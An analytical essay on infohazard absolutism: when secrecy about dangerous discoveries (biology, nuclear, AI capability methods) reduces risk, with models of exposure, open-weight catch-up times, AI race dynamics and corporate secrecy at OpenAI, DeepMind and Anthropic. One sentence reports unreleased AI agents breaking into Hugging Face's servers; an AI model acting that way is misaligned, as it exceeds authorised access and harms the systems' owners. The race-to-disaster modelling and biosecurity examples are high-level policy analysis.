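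*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* raises a historical objection to its own proposal. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, takes this as a concession that the historical record does not support the proposal. The original paper says only that it is "not at all clear" the principle would have done good on balance. It suggests that people remember successful mavericks better than failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. A few famous cases cannot settle how often acting alone has helped, but they do count against any rule that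 forbids it in every case.

### Who would find it anyway?

Premise 3 depends on who the potential misusers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the only likely attackers are a few highly skilled ones, they probably know the easy discoveries already, so sharing those discoveries helps defenders and adds little risk. But if there are many unskilled attackers, most of them might never reach even an easy insight alone. Nonlinear's summaries mention the poisoning of Tylenol painkiller capsules. People could have done this long before, but the cases came all at once after the idea received publicity.

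The absolutist has a stronger case here than critics sometimes allow, because most enemies are not competent enough to work out the information themselves. Pointing out that a competent enemy could do so does not answer the argument. Shevlane and Dafoe made a similar argument about fake news. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may employ researchers who can reproduce a published method without help, but they argued that one should consider the whole population of wrongdoers, not just the most capable.

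They also observed that different parts of a publication help different people. A scientific insight is most useful to skilled groups that were already close to it. These groups can often reconstruct the code from the paper, so the code is more useful to less skilled groups. A model's weights are most useful to those who cannot afford to train their own. A developer that publishes an idea and withholds the weights therefore hinders poor attackers but hardly hinders rich ones.

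Premise 3 also holds only until someone else rediscovers the secret. For some AI work that happens quickly, since models with public weights catch up with closed ones in "only a few months", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). The time should vary by field. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect AI to speed up research most where a computer can check the results. This suggests that a training method will stay secret for less time than a finding that takes years of laboratory work to confirm.

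Researchers sometimes defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this from the decision, because if every laboratory reasons that way, they all publish. They think a researcher should instead ask what she would want the whole field to do. That is a fair reply when her colleagues share her norms, since they could all hold back together. It doesn't apply to an attacker or an unscrupulous competitor who finds the method independently, and Shevlane and Dafoe do count independent discovery by attackers as a reason publication may add little harm.

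### What silence takes from defenders

An absolutist can defend premise 4 by pointing out that slower science and lost sales look trivial beside the death of a billion people. If secrecy had no other drawbacks, the premise would be hard to reject.

They are not, because information about a danger can also help people prevent it. One essay that Nonlinear summarises puts the value of a public statement about an extreme risk as

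*V* = Δ*I* − Δ*I*<sub>H</sub>

where Δ*I* is the rise in the chance of survival because people are better prepared, and Δ*I*<sub>H</sub> is the rise in the chance of catastrophe because attackers learn something. Both terms concern the same catastrophe, so its size cancels out. If a warning makes a successful attack one percentage point more likely through misuse and three points less likely through preparation, it should go out, whether the attack would kill a thousand people or a billion. High stakes favour silence only when silence makes the catastrophe less likely.

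Whether it does is the question that Shevlane and Dafoe tried to answer field by field. Besides a good remedy that spreads easily, defenders need enough people to work on it, and they gain only if they did not already have the knowledge. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Other fields do not:

- **Viruses.** Some are very difficult to vaccinate against. There was still no vaccine for HIV when the authors wrote, decades after its discovery. Knowledge of how to make such a virus gives an attacker a weapon and gives a defender little to build on.
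- **Drones.** A drone can strike an oil facility at many points and approach each from many directions, so nobody can simply block its path.
- **Nuclear engineering.** A centrifuge blueprint published in the 1960s would have helped a country enrich uranium for a bomb, but not build a better bunker. Had India and Pakistan both received it, each would have become better able to destroy the other's cities.

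They thought AI was often closer to these cases than to software, because AI misuse tends to exploit the ways people deal with one another. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and can't be patched by an engineer. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls and deal with the false alarms. Attackers can also learn to evade a detector. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news so that researchers could study it, filtered its output through a detector and found that the remaining articles were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them.

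Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction" of AI cases. This supports premise 4 but doesn't justify an absolute rule, because a significant fraction is not all, and because they left out every benefit of publishing other than security. The balance has also shifted in one respect since 2020, because AI models such as Claude Mythos Preview now find serious flaws in ordinary software, where Shevlane and Dafoe's framework favours disclosure once a fix is ready.

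In one case from biology, withholding information hindered work on a defence. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, a potent poison, which they said existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin, and the journal agreed because there was no antidote. Withholding it also limited the number of laboratories that could work on an antidote. When other laboratories later obtained the bacteria, their tests contradicted the first report on both how different the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked. The secrecy had protected people from a smaller danger than the researchers believed, and had made their mistake harder to find. The case is also a warning about premise 5, because the researchers misjudged the danger despite acting in good faith, but how well gatekeepers judge in general is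 a larger question.

Lewis and colleagues considered the toxin a possible weapon of terror but not a threat to civilisation, and leaned towards at least limited disclosure. They thought the reasons for disclosure had to be stronger in the case of mousepox. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations added an immune-system gene to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. The same change might let smallpox, a related virus, escape its vaccine.

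Experts still disagreed about publication. Some thought the paper should never have appeared, while others credited it with prompting work on drugs against smallpox, because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough. The Australian government favoured publication largely because another team might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what it could create. So even where the danger is as great as premise 1 describes, withholding research may leave people exposed to it.

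### Ten years with a dangerous flaw

A simple example shows how premises 3 and 4 interact. A researcher finds a flaw in a control system that many power stations use. We can measure exposure as the number of years in the next decade when attackers know about the flaw and no defence is in place. We assume that a defence takes two years to build once defenders know about the flaw and then works completely, and that attackers will rediscover the flaw after one year if nobody publishes it.

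If the researcher publishes, attackers and defenders learn of the flaw at the same time. The defence is ready two years later, so the exposure lasts two years.

If she tells nobody, attackers find the flaw at the end of the first year. Defenders learn about it only from the first attack and then need two years. The exposure again lasts two years but starts a year later.

If she privately warns the defenders, they start work at once and finish at the end of the second year. By then attackers have known for one year, so the exposure lasts one year.

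The table adds a case with slower rediscovery and two in which no defence is possible.

| Time to build a defence | Attackers rediscover the flaw after | Exposure if published | Exposure under total secrecy | Exposure after a private warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2 years | 8 years | 2 years | 2 years | None |
| No defence possible | 1 year | 10 years | 9 years | 9 years |
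| No defence possible | 8 years | 10 years | 2 years | 2 years |

When a defence is possible, slower rediscovery under total secrecy moves the two years of exposure from the start of the decade to the end but does not shorten them, because nobody uses the seven extra years to prepare. A private warning lets defenders use that time. When no defence is possible, there is nothing to prepare, and the only benefit of secrecy is the delay itself, which is one year with fast rediscovery and eight with slow.

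An absolutist can rightly object that some years of exposure are worse than others. Publication might reveal the flaw to a hundred hostile groups and rediscovery to only five, so two years of exposure would be much worse after publication. Total secrecy can therefore be better than publication even when a defence exists. But with the private warning, too, only the five groups would have the flaw, and they could exploit it for half as long as under total secrecy.

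A better objection is that warnings leak. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the private warning reaches attackers at once, which makes it as bad as publication. Expected exposure in the first row of the table is then 1.2 years, still well below the two years under total secrecy. In the last row it is 3.6 years, which is worse than total secrecy. The objection holds where there is no defence to build, because the warning then has no benefit to offset the risk of a leak.

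Other assumptions change the result less than one might expect. If defenders would have found the flaw on their own after six months, total secrecy leaves a year and a half of exposure instead of two years, which is still worse than the warning. If attackers exploit the flaw for a year before anyone notices, total secrecy leaves three years of exposure.

Total secrecy is therefore the best policy only if there is no useful defence and rediscovery takes longer than the danger lasts. In the last row, secrecy keeps the exposure down to two years only because the count stops after ten. Over twenty years, the exposure would be twelve. Some discoveries may meet both conditions. One example would be a complete recipe, which few people could work out for themselves, for a weapon that nobody can stop.

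A permanent rule also requires that secrecy not cause a catastrophe itself. Secrecy could do so in one of Bostrom's four kinds of vulnerability, where normally responsible people use a technology for its expected benefits and accidentally destroy civilisation because of a hidden flaw. The only protection is for somebody to notice the flaw and tell the others.

Something close to this happened in 1942, when Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, alerted his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The calculations happened to be right. But twelve years later, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would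 not contribute.

Teller's idea was dangerous information by any definition, because if it had been correct, anyone who knew it and had a bomb could have ended life on Earth. His colleagues did not already know it. Under the strong version, he would have kept it to himself, and the first test would have gone ahead without anyone checking whether he was right.

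## How long a secret lasts when developers compete

In the power-station example, the value of total secrecy depended partly on how long others would take to rediscover the flaw, and the figures of one year and eight years were assumptions. For capability insights there is now some evidence, and it mostly suggests that rediscovery takes months rather than years, at least for discoveries that competitors are already looking for.

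### How competitors find out

Competing developers want the same things, such as cheaper training and better reasoning, so they tend to look in the same places. Suppose a discovery takes each team five years on average, independently of the others. After one team succeeds, a single competitor would need another five years on average, but the fastest of nine competitors would need only about seven months. Real teams also read the same papers and use similar chips, so their discoveries may come even closer together, as when Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in 2026.

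In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom named the movement of staff and interns between companies as an important way for ideas to spread. He also observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputation, and that the best young researchers probably care about this most. A company that publishes nothing may therefore struggle to hire the people most likely to make discoveries.

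A company also cannot sell a capability without revealing that the capability exists. Once the product is on sale, competitors know that the problem can be solved and can measure how well the product solves it.

They can also learn from the product's answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and the new model acquires some of the old one's abilities even if nobody knows how the old one got them. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when the Chinese company trained small models on the outputs of its own large R1 model, they reasoned better than the ordinary versions of those models.

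Finally, AI systems now do part of the research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any international ban on such research could begin. A company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, which should shorten rediscovery time for everyone with chips and a capable model. But automation may also help the leader keep its secrets, because its best research model may be unreleased and competitors cannot hire it away. The size of the effect depends partly on how much a shortage of computing power slows research, which Scher notes nobody has publicly established.

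### What a discovery costs to repeat

A secret is safer if few competitors can afford the experiments that would uncover it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing resources such experiments had used. He listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose developers had described their training in detail. All 36 concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. For each, he added up the computation used to train every model in the original paper and noted the hardware.

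About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. A limit on total computation equal to the amount used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed about half of them. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, came from experiments on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

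Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the results were as good. Some still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s.

Barnett concluded that limits on computing power were unlikely to slow AI progress dramatically on their own. His figures also suggest that a university or start-up could afford to rediscover many of the insights that a large company might try to keep secret.

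The study's results do not show how long rediscovery would take, and they probably understate its cost. Published papers often leave out failed experiments, and many of the papers did not test whether the innovation still helped in a large model. The study also could not cover innovations that closed developers had kept secret, which are the ones at issue here.

The cost is also rising. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware about 2.1-fold, while computing power per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which every leading developer could afford but few universities could.

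Competitors can catch up without finding the same idea, however. Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, if the researcher told only her employer about her hundredfold speed-up, competitors could reach the same efficiency by other routes in a little over four years. They could match a threefold saving in about a year. Her employer would stay ahead for longer only if it could combine her method with everyone else's improvements.

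### From o1 to R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave the general approach as large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Two charts showed that o1 did better with more training and more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

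The announcement did not explain how OpenAI had rewarded the model or which problems it had used. OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary. Its reasons included "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train their models on o1's reasoning.

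In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, together with its weights and a paper that explained the method. The company had started from a model it already had. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a simple program checked whether each one was correct and in the required format. The training process then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation

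Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. If four answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

DeepSeek first tried this without any human examples of reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above o1's result. The finished R1 went through further stages, partly because the first version's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. CTV News reported that DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, not counting the base model it had already built.

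Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 came 130 days after the first closed model with an equally good score. OpenAI had kept its method secret, but within those 130 days a competitor had published one that worked about as well.

It is hard to say which route mattered most. DeepSeek may have been close already, since its training algorithm came from a paper published earlier in 2024. In its announcement, OpenAI also told every competitor that the approach worked and that more computation would keep improving it, an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense.

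Distillation may have helped too. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers suspected distillation, but DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* reports that the base model's training data included "a significant number" of answers from OpenAI's systems, though DeepSeek described their inclusion as incidental.

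The case also shows that one competitor can end a secret by publishing it. A company that is behind may have good reason to do so, because it can win users and recruits by giving away what the leader sells. R1's publication had a large effect on other researchers. Scientific American quoted the view that R1 might have influenced almost all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models.

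But R1 came unusually quickly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1's release.

### The lag in 2026

Broader evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The usual method is to take the best open-weight model's score and measure how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

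In the latest estimate, from December 3, 2026, Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. The other major releases for which he gives figures were 71 to 175 days behind at launch.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a more cautious method for the period from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model, given the uncertainty in their scores. The average lag between the two dates was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher.

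Two further estimates concern hacking and other cyber capabilities. One is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the other is from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The table also includes an older estimate by Epoch AI, quoted in *Beyond the Binary*.

| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
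|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI in 2024, quoted in *Beyond the Binary* | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AI Security Institute, reported by Semafor in August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
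| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | About 3 months |

The longer lag on private tests is a reason to distrust the shortest estimates. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models may work harder at raising their scores on public tests, which would make their models look better than they are.

These figures also measure the time between products, not between discoveries. A developer may use a method internally for months before selling a product based on it, so a secret can last longer than the table indicates. It can also end sooner, if other closed developers catch up before the open ones do. For misuse, the date that matters is usually the open-weight release, because users can then remove the model's safeguards, while for a race between companies it is the date when the nearest competitor catches up.

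### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first advanced AI, and the winner's choices decide whether the race ends in disaster.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

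A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so it does not mind who wins when *e* is 0 and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. A high *μ* means skill counts for more than skimping on safety. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

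If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses *s* = *μ* / (*en*), or complete safety if that is 1 or more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

If everyone knows everything, the outcome depends on Δ, the best team's lead over the second-best. The leader can raise its safety level to Δ / *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

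The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for some sample values:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns its lead is small has a reason to cut precautions. But more information is not always worse. In the last row, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, it is safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own capability.

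The model is deliberately simple, with one winner, no government and no chance for a team to change course when it sees what the others do. Armstrong and colleagues still thought total ignorance was fairly realistic in 2013, because nobody knew how hard advanced AI would be to build. It is less realistic now that companies advertise their models' test scores.

### Knowing a rival's position and knowing its methods

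The race model supports some secrecy about a team's position, meaning how capable it is compared with the others, but does not deal with methods. With o1, OpenAI published its position in detail and kept its method secret, which is nearly the opposite of the secrecy that the race model supports.

Sharing methods matters indirectly, because it changes how capable the teams are. If a leader's methods reach everyone, its lead shrinks and it has less room for precautions, much as Bostrom argued in 2017. This is a reason to withhold methods too, but only if the leader uses its lead to be careful.

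Bostrom thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. It would help governments and the public prepare, and more accurate forecasts of the risks could bring more investment in controlling them. He acknowledged in a note that, in the race model, the same openness makes disaster more likely. A critic can fairly object that the model leaves out the outsiders who would use the information.

Both papers suggest making the teams less hostile. In the table, halving the enmity between two fully informed teams lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggested joint projects and sharing technology, and warned that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need. Bostrom favoured openness about goals and governance, and arrangements such as developers owning one another's stock, so that each gains if another succeeds.

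He also considered a developer that publishes freely at first and stops when the technology becomes dangerous. This would bring the early benefits of openness without the later danger. But competitors would know the developer could stop at any time, so its early openness would give them little reason to trust that it would share the benefits of advanced AI.

Secrecy also favours large developers. Bostrom illustrated this with a model in which building an AI requires several key ideas, and a closed group has to find all of them itself. Suppose one researcher finds a given idea about once in a hundred years of work. A group of 100 is then about 64 times as likely as a lone researcher to succeed within a year if the AI needs one idea, and about 4,000 times as likely if it needs two. If everyone publishes, a small group can use the ideas others have found and add the last one itself.

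### When a few months are enough

Defenders of secrecy can accept all these estimates and still argue that a few months may decide the outcome. If the safety work takes six months, as in Bostrom's example, a developer with a seven-month lead can do it and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead cannot. Some of the estimates for 2026 are longer than six months and others are shorter. Defenders are right when the lead is longer than the safety work takes and the developer uses it to do that work. If the developer uses the lead to build something more powerful instead, the delay does not improve safety.

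Some secrets should also last longer than Barnett's figures suggest. Scher cites reports from practitioners that many ideas work well in small experiments but fail in large ones. He also cites a study that found the benefit of several important innovations depends on the scale of training. A university team might think of the right idea but be unable to tell it from dozens that will fail. A large developer's record of failed experiments is valuable for the same reason, and nobody can work it out from a finished product.

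Secrecy can keep the results of large-scale experiments from universities, small firms and most criminals, who cannot run the experiments themselves. It protects much less against another frontier developer, which has the chips and is probably already running similar experiments.

Defenders also argue that one group's restraint adds to the restraint of others, as the example of the nine competitors shows. If all nine would publish the discovery as soon as they found it, it would become public after about seven months on average. If one keeps quiet, the average rises by less than a month. If seven keep quiet, the average is two and a half years, and if an eighth joins them, it is five.

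Critics are therefore right to doubt that one company's restraint achieves much when most others publish, though it achieves a great deal when nearly everyone else is already holding back. Even then, the nine competitors can all use what they find, so withholding it from publication may keep a dangerous method from the public without slowing the race between them.

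## Safety secrecy and commercial secrecy

The critics' main economic objection to infohazard absolutism is that a rule against sharing information leaves its holder free to use it. If the researcher's employer keeps the cheap training method secret, it can train the same model for a hundredth of the cost or do a hundred times as much training for the same money, and it keeps the profit either way. Meanwhile, competitors pay to search for something that already exists, regulators plan for slower progress than is taking place, and the public hears about neither.

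### Keeping a secret and using it

Sharing and use are separate choices, and they combine in four ways.

| | The holder uses the method | The holder does not use it |
|---|---|---|
| **The holder publishes it** | Everyone can build more capable AI, and competition spreads the profit | Everyone else can build more capable AI |
| **The holder keeps it secret** | The holder alone builds more capable AI and keeps the profit | Nobody builds on it until someone rediscovers it |

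Keeping a method secret helps prevent misuse by criminals, even if the company that holds the method uses it. But secrecy does not prevent the creation of a powerful system that nobody can control unless the company also refrains from using the method, because it could still build the system itself.

The strong version of absolutism limits use, but only by accident. Training a large model takes a team, and a researcher who can't tell anyone about her method can't persuade her employer to adopt it. The weak version does not limit use. Conjecture's policy even covered the case where the company itself used a published technique to speed up training, and it prohibited only letting outsiders find out.

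In a recent example, Anthropic let METR examine how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a British parliamentary committee, says METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That information is presumably useful to Anthropic too, and the redactions do not slow Anthropic down.

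The same question arises for whole models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies have debated whether to stop releasing their most powerful models and use them only internally. A company that did so would give up some sales, but it could still use the models for research and sell products based on them. It would also still risk an accident, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were unreleased models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some insiders want the companies to stop training new models, which would restrict use as well as sharing.

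### Why silence reveals so little

Suppose that publishing a method would bring outsiders benefits worth *B*, do them harm worth *H*, and cost the company profit worth *P*. Suppose also that the company feels a share *s* of what happens to outsiders, through its reputation, lawsuits or its managers' consciences. It gains from publishing only if

*s*(*B* − *H*) > *P*

whereas outsiders gain whenever *B* is larger than *H*. Take invented values of 1% for *s* and $100 million for *P*. The company will publish only if the net benefit to outsiders is more than $10 billion. If publication would do outsiders $5 billion of net good, the company stays silent, and if it would do them $5 billion of net harm, the company also stays silent. Somebody who sees only the silence cannot tell the two cases apart.

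A company's silence is more informative when publishing would be profitable. If release would earn the company $50 million and it still refuses, the same formula implies that it expects more than $5 billion of net harm. Publishing is sometimes profitable because research attracts recruits and customers.

### OpenAI from 2015 to GPT-4

OpenAI's founders thought about recruitment from the start. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of their emails, which became public through a lawsuit between two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. In November 2015, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The next month, he drafted a public statement that committed the new nonprofit to spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible".

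On January 2, 2016, someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The email linked to a blog post setting out the argument. Musk forwarded the email to Altman and two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

Sutskever replied within the hour. He took the post to be about a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes overwhelmingly capable. He reasoned that if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the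 short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

In the full exchange, Sutskever's reason for future secrecy was safety, and the self-interested reason he gave was for openness. The exchange therefore doesn't support reading the remark about not sharing the science as a business plan with a safety excuse, which is how it can look when quoted alone. But nobody in the exchange suggested that OpenAI should refrain from using the science it withheld. OpenAI would build AI with it and share the benefits afterwards.

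The founders also worried about competition. Musk wrote in February 2016 that a victory for DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory and owned by Google, would be "really bad news". People who believe this have little reason to keep safety and commercial advantage apart, because anything that helps their own laboratory win appears to serve both, and even they find it hard to separate the two motives.

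In March 2016, Brockman drafted answers for a *Wired* fact-checker. He wrote that OpenAI thought it best to give away its research for the time being, but might later decide not to share a dangerous technology immediately. In all cases, it would give away "all the benefits". That promise partly answers the economic objection, since an organization that gives away the proceeds of a secret gains less by keeping it. But the promise was easier for a small nonprofit than for OpenAI in 2025, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called the most valuable private company in the world.

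OpenAI held back the larger GPT-2 models in 2019 for fear of misuse. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it cited the competitive landscape as well as the safety implications of large models as reasons for omitting details such as the model's size, hardware and training method.

OpenAI did not explain which reason applied to which detail. A model's size is useful to a competitor deciding how much to spend, but of little use to a fraudster who could not afford to train such a model. An absolutist can reply that the competitor is the real danger, because knowing the size would help it move faster in the AI race. That may be true, but withholding the size also protects OpenAI's market share.

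### DeepMind's embargo

At Google DeepMind, the reported motive was mainly commercial. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had made its research harder to publish to protect its competitive edge. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes rules that included a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals. The embargo applied to generative AI work that the company considered strategic.

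DeepMind responded that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. It said it still shared a great deal with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

Google had a good commercial reason to change course. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company "putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". Patents might have protected Google while letting it publish, but AI companies usually gain little from disclosure. Google did patent parts of the design, yet "nobody paid Google for it", the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla remarked in 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups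 have never published a research paper"). In the same article, the AI researcher Nur Ahmed contrasted this with the drug industry, where patents protect published findings.

The article is mainly about a study by John Ioannidis, who researches how science works, and his colleagues. They looked for scientific papers from all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author. The study overstates how much these companies hide, because it did not count blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work. Most of the companies don't build frontier models, so danger is unlikely to explain most of the missing papers.

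Several 2026 estimates found that open-weight models took about six months to catch up with closed ones. A six-month embargo may therefore delay a paper until much of its commercial value has gone. One could also defend the embargo on safety grounds if the paper contained a capability insight and DeepMind spent the six months on precautions.

The other restriction is harder to defend on safety grounds. Former DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that the company was reluctant to publish studies showing that its Gemini model was weaker than competitors such as GPT-4. Such comparisons would teach an attacker very little. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which ITdaily attributes to a wish not to appear hostile. Safety might justify delaying a paper on a competitor's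 vulnerability until the competitor has fixed it, but a wish not to appear hostile would justify withholding the paper indefinitely.

### What companies leave out

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about the foundation models they build. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 questions concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks; and 36 concern what happens after release.

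Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies, and the average was about 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Among companies also scored in 2024, OpenAI fell by 14 points, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Anthropic lost only 5 and Google 6.

The fall in scores overstates how much companies changed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Stanford CRFM's page for the project, notes that the team applied a stricter standard to several questions in 2025. The researchers also gathered the information for six companies themselves, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But some companies did become more secretive about the same facts. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024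 but not in 2025.

The topics companies keep secret are better evidence of their motives than their average level of disclosure. If danger explained the secrecy, companies would hide what is dangerous and disclose the rest. They are indeed least open about training data and computing power, and those details would help a competitor build a stronger model. But they are also among the least open about how people use their models and how those models affect the economy. A breakdown of customers by country would not help anyone make a weapon, but it would be useful to a competitor's sales department.

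The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which release their flagship models' weights but scored only 30 on average. Safety seems unlikely to be the reason for withholding the sources of a model's training data from people who can download the model itself. Commercial advantage and fear of copyright lawsuits are more likely reasons.

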